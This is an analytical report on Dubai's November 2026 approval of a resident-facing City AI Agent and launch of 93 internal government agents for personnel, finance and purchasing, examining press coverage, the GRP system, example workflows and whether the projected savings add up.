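# Dubai's City AI Agent and its 93 government AI agents

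## What Dubai announced on 18 November 2026

The City AI Agent is a planned artificial intelligence system through which residents of Dubai would deal with the emirate's government. A resident would state a need once, and the system would carry out the necessary procedures across the departments involved. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Crown Prince of Dubai, approved the plan on 18 November 2026. The same day he launched the Government Resources AI Agents, 93 agents that do personnel, finance and purchasing work inside the government and do not handle residents' requests.

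News coverage often conflated the City AI Agent with the internal agents. The day's most quoted figures, savings of 812,000 working hours and Dh151 million (about $41 million), apply only to the internal agents. Officials gave no savings figure for the City AI Agent.

### The event and the people

Sheikh Hamdan made the announcement at the AI Retreat on the first day of Dubai Future Week, which ran from 18 to 21 November at Emirates Towers and the Museum of the Future. Dubai Media Office, the emirate's official press office, presented the week in *Under Hamdan bin Mohammed's directives, Dubai Future Week to be held* as a way of bringing established events into one programme. The retreat was previously part of Dubai AI Week, whose website describes it as a closed-door gathering of more than 100 decision-makers and AI leaders. If the 2026 retreat was also closed, outsiders saw no demonstration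 there, and the public has to rely on the official account and the press reports based on it.

WAM, the UAE's state news agency, wrote the fullest version of that account in Arabic, and the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan printed it as *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves the "City AI Agent" initiative* (2026). In English, *Dubai's 'City AI Agent' initiative to transform government operations*, from the local radio station TAG 91.1, gives the same facts and reproduces the Dubai Media Office's post on X that Sheikh Hamdan "approves" the City AI Agent. The reports share their figures and much of their wording. They repeat one official account, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

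Sheikh Hamdan chairs the Executive Council of Dubai, the board of trustees of Dubai Future Foundation, and the committee that approves much of the emirate's technology policy. Dubai Future Foundation, a government foundation led by chief executive Khalfan Belhoul, organised the week.

Digital Dubai is the authority that runs the government's shared technology. Its director general, Hamad Obaid Al Mansoori, spoke for the City AI Agent and described a move from a government that uses AI to one built to work with it. Officials call the result an "AI-native government", meaning one that designs its procedures around AI from the start rather than just adding AI to existing ones. WAM did not report which body will build or run the City AI Agent. Digital Dubai is the obvious guess because of Al Mansoori's prominence.

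### Four systems at different stages

The official account covers four systems, and the verb it uses for each is the best available guide to how far along that system is.

| System | What Sheikh Hamdan did | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City AI Agent | Approved it | Handling residents' requests across Dubai's government entities |
| Government Resources AI Agents (the 93 agents) | Launched them | Personnel, finance and purchasing work inside the government |
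| NxtBI | Launched it | Giving officials AI support in making decisions |
| Dubai Nexus | Reviewed it | Not explained, beyond support for the City AI Agent |

(A government entity is a department, authority or other public body of the emirate.)

The approval of the City AI Agent lets work go ahead but doesn't show that a working system exists, and nothing in WAM's text suggests that a resident could use it in November 2026. The launch of the 93 agents is a stronger claim. WAM describes them as working on Government Resource Planning (GRP), the shared software in which Dubai's government entities keep their personnel, finance and purchasing records. But a launch at a retreat doesn't establish how many of the 85 entities in the plan had agents at work that day. The wording is weakest for Dubai Nexus, where the Arabic verb means only that Sheikh Hamdan looked at it or received a briefing on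 it.

WAM describes the 93 agents, NxtBI and Dubai Nexus as enabling the next phase of government and supporting the development of the City AI Agent. So the City AI Agent, the resident-facing system in the headlines, is the least advanced of those with a stated purpose, and it is meant to draw on the others. WAM did not explain how software for personnel and purchasing would help residents. Shared infrastructure and experience in running agents are plausible links.

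### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using other computer systems. Suppose a shop owner needs a permit for a new sign. A chatbot can tell the owner which form to fill in and where to send it, but the owner still does the work. Fixed-rule automation does part of the work by following steps a programmer wrote in advance, such as issuing the permit if the owner has paid the fee and the sign is under two metres wide. If the rules don't cover a case, the software stops or gets it wrong. An agent is given a goal and a set of tools, such as access to a licence register and the ability to submit a form. Instead of following a sequence written in advance, the model chooses each step based on the result of the last, until it finishes or passes the case to an official. This makes an agent useful for irregular cases but also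 harder to predict, and because it can change real records, its mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer.

Dubai's officials call this kind of AI "Agentic AI". Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai's private sector*, from May 2026, describes it as "self-executing and self-leading" artificial intelligence. In June 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed chairs meeting of the Higher Committee*, Sheikh Hamdan contrasted traditional AI tools with systems that can execute tasks, make decisions and manage operations. The Arabic texts use a milder term that translates roughly as "assisting AI". None of these descriptions specifies how much an agent may do before a human official has to agree, so the label "agent" alone doesn't show how independent any of the 93 are.

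### How the headlines joined two systems into one

The clearest example of the mix-up comes from Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper. Saseendran's report is headlined *Dubai launches "City AI Agent" to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*, but Sheikh Hamdan only approved that system. The line beneath the headline says he approved the 93 agents, which he in fact launched, and gives their savings in hours and dirhams. Below that, a photo caption describes a future in which residents use an AI assistant instead of several government websites and apps. Anyone who read only the top of the page would reasonably conclude that Dubai had switched on 93 agents to serve the public, and that these would save 812,000 hours.

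The body of the same article corrects this. Saseendran reports that Sheikh Hamdan approved the City AI Agent and launched the 93 agents, which cover human resources, finance and procurement and operate within the GRP system. Saseendran mentions the savings in the sentence about GRP. TAG 91.1 makes the same distinction.

Other outlets avoided the problem by leaving the internal agents out of their headlines. Emirates 24|7's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves City AI Agent initiative at Dubai Future Week* (2026) has the right verb and doesn't mention the 93. An Arabic headline, Emarat Al Youm's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves the City AI Agent and launches Seed of Hope* (2026), pairs the approval with a fundraising campaign for cancer patients that he started the same day. The Media Office's post on X also omits the 93 agents, though it includes the campaign and a programming contest with a Dh1 million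 prize. The mistake therefore seems to have come from condensing a long announcement into a headline and subheading, not from the government's short announcement.

Other outlets also changed how the savings were presented. WAM's Arabic introduces the passage with *min al-mustahdaf* ("it is targeted that"). The target is for the agents to carry out more than 34 million tasks a year, with the savings following from that. Saseendran and TAG 91.1 both use "expected" instead, and the Gulf News subheading omits even that qualifier. "Expected" suggests that someone has grounds to think the savings will happen, not just that an organisation wants them. WAM's wording is therefore preferable, and WAM reports no measured result.

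Digital Dubai and Dubai Future Foundation released their annual report on AI in the emirate at the same retreat. TradeArabia's *Dubai State of AI Report focuses on scaling transformation* gives the report's main finding as more than 90 AI applications at work in 20 government entities. That figure is easy to confuse with the 93 agents, but it covers AI applications of any kind already in use. The 93 are specialised agents for three administrative fields, inside one shared system, with planned savings across 85 entities. Some agents may appear in both counts, but the two figures don't show whether any do.

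### What officials left out

WAM's account gives no launch date for the City AI Agent and does not name the first services it would handle. It also names no AI models or suppliers and gives no budget. The English reports do not provide these details either.

Some missing details are to be expected in a newly approved plan, since the government may not have chosen a supplier or a first service. Their absence is harder to explain for the 93 agents, which have already launched and so must already have models, a supplier and funding. Without a budget, readers also can't tell whether the Dh151 million saving is before or after the cost of the agents.

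### Dubai's government and the federal government

Dubai is one of the seven emirates that form the United Arab Emirates. The federal constitution reserves some subjects for the federal government, including foreign affairs, defence, nationality, passports and residence, and leaves the rest to the emirates. Dubai therefore has its own courts and its own departments for roads, land registration, municipal services and other matters. The City AI Agent and the 93 agents belong to this emirate-level government. The City AI Agent is meant to coordinate procedures across Dubai's entities, but Dubai made no promise about federal ones in the announcement. A newcomer to the city needs a residence permit, which is a federal matter, as well as a home.

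Dubai's programme is easy to confuse with the federal one because the same people hold office at both levels. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum is Ruler of Dubai and also Vice President and Prime Minister of the UAE. His son, Sheikh Hamdan, is Crown Prince of Dubai and also the federal Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Defence. Nine days after the retreat, The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) covered his role in the UAE's programme, not Dubai's. Khalil (2026), in *Omar Al Olama*, an Arabic report named after the UAE's minister of state for AI, says the minister aims to deliver half of federal government services through AI agents within two years. The planned federal assistant, Mira, and the shared platform for agents, FedAI, also cover federal services.

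### The path to the announcement

Dubai spent the preceding year building shared technology for its departments and promoting agents to private companies. It turned to agents for public services late in that sequence.

On 19 October 2025, Sheikh Hamdan approved a package of AI projects, set out in Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves new AI initiatives to fast-track Dubai's digital transformation* (2025). The project most relevant to later events is the AI Infrastructure Empowerment Platform, a secure shared environment with ready-made AI services, so that each government entity doesn't have to build its own. The package also includes Unicorn 30, a programme for start-ups. Sheikh Hamdan set up the Dubai AI Acceleration Taskforce to coordinate the entities' plans. The taskforce grew out of discussions between the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence and the chief AI officers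 of 27 entities. The announcement refers to AI tools and AI applications but does not use the word "agentic".

Agentic AI had become the headline term by 4 May 2026, when Sheikh Hamdan launched a two-year programme to move Dubai's private sector to it. The programme included training for business councils, incubators for companies that make agents, and dedicated funds. As the Dubai Media Office described it, the programme was for companies and set no goal for government departments.

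On 11 June 2026, the Higher Committee for Future Technology Development and the Digital Economy, which Sheikh Hamdan chairs, considered the plan for carrying this out. Its targets are to reach 295,000 companies, deliver 100 specialised AI assistants over two years and support the founding of 50 Agentic AI companies. According to the Dubai Media Office, Sheikh Hamdan reviewed this plan and approved other items at the meeting, including a talent network and a "digital twin" surveillance system for Dubai Police with a pilot of 150 cameras. The committee also heard that 27 government entities had used the infrastructure platform since its launch. The 100 assistants are for the private sector and have no stated connection with the 93 agents.

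On 5 October 2026, Dubai Future Foundation began the direct forerunner of the City AI Agent, a programme to help departments design public services that run on agents. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) reports that the programme would assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government entities. According to an Arabic report, Al Bayan's *Dubai Future Foundation develops government services with artificial intelligence* (2026), the programme is run by the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which the foundation supervises. Digital Dubai contributes infrastructure, data and governance rules, and the emirate's electronic security centre sets the security requirements. Companies with the Dubai AI Seal, a government accreditation, help with the development. In the first phase, the organisers were to review more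 than 300 possible uses and choose those worth developing, with the aim of producing early prototypes.

Sheikh Hamdan approved the City AI Agent about six weeks later. Departments had only recently begun choosing which services to hand to agents, and an agent that coordinates procedures across departments needs more than one that handles a single service.

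## What the 93 agents do in personnel, finance and purchasing

The 93 agents have a narrower job than the City AI Agent because they all work inside one computer system, the shared GRP. But Digital Dubai does not appear to have named any task they carry out, in English or Arabic. WAM gives the number of agents and the three fields they cover, and Saseendran gives no more detail. The best evidence about their work is indirect and comes from the records GRP holds, the simpler automation Digital Dubai tried there first, and the way such software normally handles leave, invoices and purchases.

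### The system underneath

GRP is a group of office programs that share one set of records, the government's version of what companies call enterprise resource planning. When an entity hires someone, the personnel program creates the record that the payroll program uses to pay that person. The system appears as GRPS in older documents, where the S stands for "systems".

Digital Dubai's *Human Resources Management System*, a service page for government departments, describes a single store of personal and job records for regular and outsourced staff, from hiring to retirement. *The Government Resource Planning (GRP) Human Resource Management System (HRMS)*, an entry in a 2025 prize contest on the website of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, gives a longer description. It covers recruitment, attendance, payroll, performance reviews and training, and mentions more than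 250 requests that have moved from paper to digital form.

The best source on finance and purchasing is Digital Dubai's *GovTech SNG GTMI Survey* (2022), a set of answers to a World Bank questionnaire. The finance program has screens for the general ledger (the master record of all accounts), bills the government owes, money others owe it, cash and fixed assets. The purchasing program handles tender notices and contracts, and includes a phone app for suppliers and a stock-tracking tool. An outside auditor, the government's financial auditor and Digital Dubai each check the system every year, but their reports aren't public.

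The survey dates GRP's finance, personnel, payroll and purchasing programs to 2001, while the ITU entry gives the system's start date as 2003. Either way, GRP had been running for about two decades before anyone connected a language model to it.

Membership in the system has grown. Gulf Today (2021) reported 70 departments and more than 73,000 employees on it when the Dubai Chamber of Commerce and Industry joined. The ITU entry lists over 85 entities and 75,000 employees, and names Dubai Police and ParkIN, a parking company, among the partners. When Dubai Customs joined, Dubai Media Office reported that the system manages 95% of the government's budget.

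The plan for the 93 agents also covers 85 entities. The match suggests that GRP has roughly 85 members, which are all the entities the agents could reach.

According to ITU, the personnel system is built on Oracle E-Business Suite 12.2.10, a commercial package from the US company Oracle. According to the 2022 survey, the finance program also uses Oracle, and the software for finance, personnel and payroll is partly bought and partly custom-written.

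That may be changing. In April 2026 Sheikh Hamdan reviewed a second generation of GRP, a joint project of Digital Dubai, the Department of Finance and the Dubai Government Human Resources Department. According to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai government entities*, it adds upgraded systems for contracts, property and maintenance to the existing ones for staff, money and purchasing, and one of its aims is to adopt AI. The announcement names no software supplier, and WAM doesn't report whether the 93 agents run on the old generation, the new one or both. If the second generation is a new commercial package, some of the 93 may have come with it, which would help explain the number. This is a guess, based on the fact that large software companies now sell ready-made agents with their newer products.

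### One connection instead of 85

The 85 entities share GRP for personnel, finance and purchasing, so each agent needs only one connection. If each entity kept its own software, an agent that checks invoices would have to log in to every system and be set up for where each one stores order numbers and how it labels deliveries. Connecting all 93 agents to 85 systems could take up to 7,905 connections, and any software update could break some of them.

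The records also have to mean the same thing in every department. In the 2022 survey, Digital Dubai said the government has a unified chart of accounts, the list of codes under which an organisation files its income and spending. An agent can therefore use the same code for office furniture in every department. The ITU entry also mentions a wide range of APIs, which are fixed ways for one program to read or change another program's records. An agent can use these instead of clicking through screens made for people.

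Entities that share the same software may still follow different rules. A police officer and a municipal engineer may have different leave entitlements, and two departments may send the same purchase to different people for approval. The agents have to apply the right rules for each entity, and someone has to enter those rules and keep them current. Eman Saleh bin Khatem, who heads policies and programmes at the human resources department, told Al Bayan that redesigning personnel processes with AI should make practice consistent between entities, which suggests that it currently varies.

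Payment was also less centralised than record-keeping, at least in 2022. Digital Dubai answered no when the World Bank asked whether there was a single treasury account with automated payments and bank reconciliation (matching the government's records against the bank's).

### What Digital Dubai has said about the work

The most detailed clue is a workshop that Digital Dubai and the human resources department ran for personnel managers. Al Bayan reported it on 29 October 2026, 20 days before Sheikh Hamdan launched the agents. The managers reviewed uses of agentic and generative AI already running in government personnel systems, looked for new ones, and discussed which to put first and how to prepare a roadmap. The newspaper doesn't name any of the uses. Khalifa Al Marri, who runs shared government services at Digital Dubai, spoke of moving from exploring opportunities to choosing practical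 uses that entities could apply and expand.

This is a slightly odd thing to say three weeks before launching 93 agents. The personnel agents may have been ready, and the workshop may have been about what should come after them. Or some of the 93 may still have been early versions on 18 November. The report does show that at least some AI was already in use in the personnel systems, which counts in the launch's favour.

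Digital Dubai has published no pilot of the 93 agents. In October 2025 it presented AI agents as "digital colleagues" at GITEX, a large technology fair in Dubai. The fair's press release, GITEX (2025), says they improve decisions and speed up work, but mentions no task in personnel, finance or purchasing. In May 2026 the federal government listed procurement among the uses of its own first agents, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026).

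The target of more than 34 million tasks a year works out to about 450 for each of the 75,000 employees, or roughly two every working day. Leave requests, invoices and purchases would be unlikely to add up to that many if each counted as one task, so a "task" is probably a smaller step, such as reading one document or checking one balance. A single leave request could then count as several tasks.

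### The software robots that came first

Digital Dubai had already tried a simpler method, robotic process automation (RPA), in the same three fields. RPA software repeats fixed steps, often by filling in the same screens a clerk would use. In *Are city governments ready to embrace the AI revolution?*, an article that seems to date from 2024, Al Nasser wrote that Digital Dubai was testing RPA on everyday administration in human resources, finance and procurement. Al Nasser is chief executive of the Dubai Data and Statistics Establishment, which is part of Digital Dubai. The 93 agents therefore handle paperwork that the authority had wanted to automate for at least two years.

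The best source of examples of that paperwork is *Smart Dubai Government*, an undated promotional case study by AutomationEdge, which supplied RPA to Digital Dubai when it was called Smart Dubai. The company's robots created new suppliers and job titles in GRP and registered employees as suppliers, which accounting systems often require before they can repay an employee's expenses. The service desk was receiving more than 50 such requests a day, and AutomationEdge claims to have cut the time for each from 15 minutes to one. It also claims to have eliminated every error in updating user information, which would be hard for any software to achieve. Even if the time figure is right, saving 14 minutes on each of 50 requests would save the whole service desk less than 12 hours a day.

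Gulf News' *Dubai Police wins UiPath Golden Distinction for automation excellence* reports that the force used its own robots to automate 34 procedures, with benefits in personnel and finance and more accurate audits of supplier invoices. The force puts its annual time savings at 82.72%, which seems too exact given how hard staff time is to measure.

The most useful numbers come from the federal Ministry of Finance. HIT 96.7's *UAE Ministry of Finance implements robotic process automation* reports that the ministry's robots worked in areas including supplier payments and payroll. They carried out 1.8 million transactions with more than 98% accuracy and saved 39,000 hours, or about 78 seconds per transaction. An error rate of just under 2% would still leave almost 36,000 transactions with mistakes for people to fix.

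Fixed steps are not always enough for a task like creating a supplier. The robot can copy a company's name from one box to another. But if the company sends a scanned trade licence in Arabic and a covering email in English, with its name spelled differently in each, the robot has no step for working out whether the two documents belong to the same company. A language model can read both, judge that they probably do, and check whether GRP already lists the supplier under a third spelling. If a page is missing, the model can write an email asking for it.

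The drawback is that a model may produce different results from the same document, and its wrong answers can look as polished as its right ones. When an RPA robot fails, a programmer can usually find the faulty step. Ordinary code is also better at arithmetic and at enforcing limits. A sensible design would use the model to read, choose the next step and write messages, and use code for the arithmetic. Digital Dubai hasn't published how the 93 agents divide this work between models and code, and some may be earlier robots with a model added.

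### A leave request

Dubai has published no design for any of the agents, so the examples of a leave request, an invoice and a purchase are illustrations. GRP contains these general kinds of record, but the people, sums, order of steps and approval points are hypothetical. The nearest thing to an official position on approval is the theme of a forum that the human resources department held in June 2026, quoted in Gulf News' *DGHR forum explores how Agentic AI is transforming jobs, public-sector decision-making* (2026): "Agents at Work. Humans in Charge. Policy as Guide." The theme doesn't specify which decisions need a human.

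An employee might write in the staff app that she needs to be away from 11 to 22 January because her father is having an operation. The agent reads her message and her record, including her type of contract, the leave she has left and any absences already booked. It also checks her entity's leave rules and who else in her team is away. The dates cover ten working days, and she has eight days of annual leave left.

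The agent first has to decide what kind of leave the employee is asking for. An ordinary form makes her choose from a list, but the agent has to work out from one sentence whether she wants annual leave or some kind of family leave, which may come with different pay and require a hospital letter. Ordinary code can count the days, but the agent then has to decide what to do about the two missing ones. It could suggest taking them unpaid or ask whether she'd rather come back earlier.

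The agent then drafts a request in GRP with the dates, the type of leave and a note about the shortfall. The employee should confirm this draft before it goes to her manager, because a wrong guess about unpaid leave would reduce her salary. If the manager approves it, the agent records the absence, and the attendance and payroll programs use that record.

The agent adds little when someone wants an ordinary week off, since GRP already has digital self-service for staff. It helps most with unclear requests like this one, which are also the requests a person most needs to check. An entity could save its managers more time by letting the agent approve short, routine absences on its own. A good test of how independent the agents are is whether any entity in Dubai allows this.

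### A supplier's invoice

Before paying a supplier, a careful organisation compares three records: what it ordered, what arrived and what the supplier is charging for. Accountants call this a three-way match. Suppose a department orders office chairs, and the records look like this (leaving out tax):

| Record | Chairs | Price per chair | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase order | 40 | Dh300 | Dh12,000 |
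| Delivery record | 38 | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Invoice | 40 | Dh300 | Dh12,000 |

The department should pay for 38 chairs, which is Dh11,400, so the invoice is Dh600 too high. An agent might handle it as follows.

1. The agent reads the invoice, which may be a scan, and extracts the supplier's name, the order number, the goods, the prices and the bank account.
2. It looks for the order in GRP. If the supplier left out the order number, the agent searches by name, date and goods, and has to judge whether "task seating, black" on the invoice means the "office chair" on the order.
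3. Ordinary code compares the three records and finds that two chairs are missing.
4. The agent looks for an explanation, such as a second delivery note or an email about a late box. It decides whether the invoice can go forward, needs a correction or should go to a person.
5. It enters the invoice in the finance program with a hold on payment, attaches the reason, and drafts a message asking the supplier for a corrected invoice.
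6. A finance officer checks the reason, sends the message, and releases the payment once the records agree.

The comparison in the third step is old technology. Accounting packages such as Oracle's could match invoices and hold payments long before language models existed. The model helps before the match, by turning a messy document into usable data, and after it, by helping to find out why the numbers differ. A clerk now does much of that work by email.

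The match also depends on records the agent can't verify. If the storekeeper counts 38 chairs but enters 40, all three records match and the department overpays by Dh600, however good the model is. A person also needs to confirm any change to the supplier's bank account through a separate channel, since payment fraud often starts with such a change.

The important setting is probably the amount below which an agent can pay an invoice without an officer's approval. An entity that lets the agent release perfectly matched invoices below, say, Dh5,000 will save more time than one that makes an officer approve every invoice, but it has to accept that the agent will sometimes pay a small bill wrongly. Digital Dubai hasn't published any such limit or said whether the agents can release payments at all.

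### A purchase request

Purchasing gives the agent more room for judgement. Suppose a team of building inspectors asks for 12 rugged laptops by March. The agent checks the request against the stock records, the department's existing contracts and its remaining budget. It finds three unused laptops in a storeroom, so it proposes buying nine. Then it enters a purchase request in GRP and sets the money aside, subject to approval by the official in charge of the budget.

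Next, the agent drafts a specification and a list of registered suppliers to invite. Fixed rules based on the size of the purchase should determine whether the department needs only a few price quotes or must hold a public tender. A purchasing officer approves the specification and the list before the department sends anything out.

Three suppliers bid. The first asks for Dh54,000 and can deliver in two weeks, while the second asks for Dh49,500 and needs five weeks. The third asks for Dh45,000 but offers a two-year warranty where the specification requires three. The agent puts the terms into one table and marks the third bid as failing the specification. The purchasing officer, or a committee if the sum is large enough, chooses the supplier and records the reason.

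The next step, turning an authorised price offer into a purchase order, needs no AI. When Dubai Customs joined GRP, the Dubai Media Office described a link to eSupply, an online purchasing platform from the company Tejari, that let staff import the offer into GRP as a purchase order.

In this example a human makes the final choice, but the agent has already shaped it. The agent might have copied the three-year warranty into the specification from an old order, in which case the cheapest offer would fail over something the inspectors never asked for. It might also have left a suitable supplier off the list, and the officer could not tell this from the comparison table because that supplier never made an offer. Approval at the end is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. The officer also needs to check the specification and the list while they can still be changed, and it would help to see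 which suppliers the agent left out and why.

### Where the agents fit in Digital Dubai's own scheme

Digital Dubai published the AI Integration Matrix, a scheme for sorting government AI, as a white paper in April 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption* describes its four categories. Systems are either internal, for government staff, or external, for the public, and within each group they are either agents or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems. In RAG, software searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the passages found. A RAG system can answer an employee's question about leave rules but can't book the leave.

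| | Agents | Document search (RAG) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal | Do back-office work; the 93 agents fit here | Help staff find policies and other official knowledge |
| External | Carry out services for the public; the City AI Agent would fit here | Answer the public's questions |

Middle East AI News' *Digital Dubai introduces AI Integration Matrix for AI adoption* defines internal agents as those that "automate back-office operations and staff workflows", and the 93 agents fit that definition well. The white paper came out about seven months before the launch, so classing them as internal agents is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

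The matrix is a planning tool that lets an entity list its AI projects, see where they overlap, and decide which to fund first. Digital Dubai had already used it internally to guide the deployment of more than 100 AI systems, and one reported benefit was less duplication between projects. The Dubai Media Office doesn't break down that total by category, so it's unclear how many were internal agents or whether any later became part of the 93.

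Real systems won't always fit a single category. The leave agent in the example searches the rules before it acts, so it does both kinds of work. The invoice agent is internal, but it reads documents from outside companies, and some of those companies may want to deceive it.

More seriously, the published descriptions of the four categories don't distinguish agents by how much they may do on their own. An agent that drafts leave requests and one that pays suppliers are both internal agents, although the difference matters a great deal when deciding how closely to supervise them.

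### NxtBI

NxtBI, which Sheikh Hamdan launched with the 93 agents, is an internal tool for officials who make decisions. Very little else about it is public. Saseendran calls it "an AI-powered decision-making platform". WAM's Arabic translates more closely as a platform for decisions supported by AI, which makes it clearer that an official still decides.

The "BI" in NxtBI may have its usual meaning of business intelligence, which is software that turns an organisation's records into charts and reports. If so, a finance director might ask NxtBI why spending on temporary staff rose in the spring and get a chart with a written explanation based on GRP records. GRP's personnel system already had business intelligence features and live dashboards, according to the ITU entry. At the 2025 fair, Digital Dubai also showed an "AI Room", which GITEX described as a real-time hub for decision-making.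 NxtBI could be a successor to either, but neither WAM nor Saseendran mentions a connection.

Their accounts don't cover which officials use NxtBI, which records it draws on, whether it recommends decisions or only supplies information for them, or whether it uses the work of the 93 agents. Without those details, NxtBI can be classified only as "internal" in Digital Dubai's matrix.

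## Whether the projected savings add up

The targets for the 93 agents are plausible, but outsiders can't check them. According to WAM, the agents are meant to carry out over 34 million tasks a year across 85 entities, freeing at least 812,000 hours of staff time and lowering costs by at least Dh151 million. WAM doesn't explain how these figures were calculated. They work out to savings of roughly 86 seconds and Dh4.40 per task, which mistakes could easily use up.

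| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time saved per task | 812,000 hours ÷ 34 million tasks | About 86 seconds |
| Money saved per task | Dh151 million ÷ 34 million tasks | About Dh4.4 |
| Money saved per hour | Dh151 million ÷ 812,000 hours | About Dh186 ($51) |
| Hours saved per entity | 812,000 hours ÷ 85 | About 9,550 |
| Money saved per entity | Dh151 million ÷ 85 | About Dh1.8 million |
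| Equivalent full-time posts | 812,000 hours ÷ 1,800 | About 450 |

The last row assumes a full-time year of 1,800 hours, or 225 eight-hour days. The figures per entity are simple averages, though Dubai Police must handle far more leave requests and invoices than a small regulator.

The projected savings are small relative to the government as a whole. The ITU entry lists 75,000 employees on GRP, so 812,000 hours is about 11 hours a year per employee, or just under three minutes per working day. That is 0.6% of their time. The National (2025) reported planned spending of Dh99.5 billion in Dubai's 2026 budget, of which Dh151 million is about 0.15%. The best reason to take the targets seriously is that a government that only wanted an impressive number could have chosen a much bigger one.

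### The size of a task

A saving of 86 seconds is more consistent with a single step, such as finding a supplier's record or copying details from an invoice, than with a whole case. It is also close to the roughly 78 seconds per transaction that the federal Ministry of Finance reported for its simpler software robots.

But the same average could come from a few much larger savings. An agent might run nine quick checks that no clerk ever did by hand, such as comparing a new supplier with every existing one, and then do one job that used to take a clerk much longer. If only one task in ten replaced human work, each of those tasks would have to save about 14 minutes to reach the same total. A finance office would notice a saving of that size, though it might not notice one of 86 seconds. AutomationEdge claimed the same 14-minute saving for each request its robots handled on the GRP service desk,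 so the figure isn't absurd either.

One request can count as several tasks, so the agents could reach the target of 34 million tasks a year by handling 3.4 million requests at ten tasks each, or 17 million at two. The hours saved could be the same in both cases, so this is the least informative of the targets.

The number is slightly odd because it divides so evenly. Thirty-four million tasks a year is exactly 400,000 for each of the 85 entities, and almost exactly 1,000 a day for each of the 93 agents. Either could be a coincidence, especially since "more than 34 million" is already rounded. But a planner would get a number like this by assuming a capacity for each agent, and probably wouldn't get it by counting the leave requests and invoices in GRP.

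### What an hour is worth

At Dh186 an hour, a full-time year of work costs about Dh335,000, or Dh27,900 a month. The government's budget allows a rough check on whether that is realistic. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves Dubai Government's General Budget for the 2024-2026* puts salaries and wages at 26% of the Dh79.1 billion planned for 2024, or about Dh20.6 billion.

It is less clear how many people share that money. GRP's 75,000 employees may include outsourced staff, whose pay could come from other parts of the budget. Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai Launches 'AI+' to Build an AI-Ready Government Workforce* describes a training programme for all Dubai government employees that aims to reach 50,000 people. Dividing the wage bill by 75,000 gives Dh152 an hour, and dividing it by 50,000 gives Dh229. The Dh186 behind the official targets is about halfway between them.

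The hourly figure looks close to the average cost of a government employee. The most likely explanation is that someone estimated the hours first and then multiplied them by a standard hourly cost. If so, the Dh151 million is the same benefit as the 812,000 hours, expressed in money, and shouldn't be counted in addition to them.

The average staff cost may also be the wrong figure for valuing these hours, because it includes senior police officers and engineers, while the agents are supposed to take over paperwork. If the people who now do that paperwork cost Dh15,000 a month, an hour of their time costs Dh100, and the same 812,000 hours are worth Dh81 million.

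Published wage data can't settle which price is right. *UAE, Dubai*, a table from GLMM, a research programme on Gulf labour and migration, reports the results of an official 2017 survey. About a third of working Emiratis in Dubai earned Dh20,000 to Dh34,999 a month, and another third earned Dh10,000 to Dh19,999. Only about 7% of foreign workers, who hold most jobs in the city, earned Dh20,000 or more. The survey is old and covers private companies as well as the government, but it shows that Dh27,900 would be an ordinary salary for an Emirati official and a very high one for most foreign clerks. The value of the hours therefore depends on who does the work now.

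Whatever an hour is worth, saving time produces a cash saving only if the government spends less. A department might end a contract for temporary clerks, pay less overtime or leave a vacancy open. If a clerk draws the same salary and spends the freed hour on other work, the budget doesn't change, although the public may get more for the same money.

Part of the Dh151 million could be cash savings from outside the payroll. An agent that catches a duplicate invoice saves its full amount, however little staff time is involved. If the total includes savings like that, the hours are worth less than Dh186 each, and the match with average pay is a coincidence. WAM's Arabic text says the agents are to reduce costs, which sounds like cash, but press releases often use such phrases for the estimated value of time saved too.

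The government also has to pay for the agents. A running cost of Dh1 per task would add up to Dh34 million a year, more than a fifth of the saving, and a cost of Dh4.4 per task would use up all of it. Having a model read one short invoice should cost far less than that. The larger costs are more likely to be software licences, testing, security, and the staff who keep the rules of 85 entities up to date.

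### Mistakes and checking

The hours in the target are worth having only if staff don't spend them correcting the agents. A simple formula gives the net saving:

> net hours = gross hours − (tasks × share needing human repair × hours per repair)

With 34 million tasks and half an hour for each repair, the results are as follows.

| Share of tasks needing repair | Tasks to repair | Hours spent on repair | Net hours | Repair time that would cancel the saving |
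| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 340,000 | 170,000 | 642,000 | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 2% | 680,000 | 340,000 | 472,000 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 5% | 1,700,000 | 850,000 | −38,000 | 29 minutes |

If 5% of tasks needed a half-hour repair, the agents would take up more government time than they saved. The break-even point is just under 4.8%. Each task saves only about 86 seconds, so one half-hour repair wipes out the time saved on about 21 other tasks.

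The half-hour repair time is an assumption, and it is too long for many mistakes. If an agent picks the wrong budget code and an officer spots it on the screen, the repair takes seconds. A wrong payroll entry takes longer, because someone has to notice it, trace it, correct the salary and reply to the employee. If the average repair took five minutes, even a 5% error rate would take only about 142,000 hours to fix.

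The federal ministry's robots got just under 2% of transactions wrong, which gives some idea of a realistic error rate. If Dubai's agents had the same error rate and each repair took half an hour, they would still save about 472,000 hours, or 58% of the target. At half an hour each, repairing the ministry's nearly 36,000 faulty transactions would take almost 18,000 hours, close to half of the 39,000 hours its robots reportedly saved. It is unclear from the ministry's announcement whether those 39,000 hours already allow for repairs.

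The formula should count only the errors agents make beyond those clerks would make, since offices already spend time correcting clerks' mistakes. If clerks get 2% of these steps wrong and agents get 3% wrong, with similar repair times, the relevant share is 1%. Digital Dubai would need the clerks' error rate to calculate this, and many offices have never measured it.

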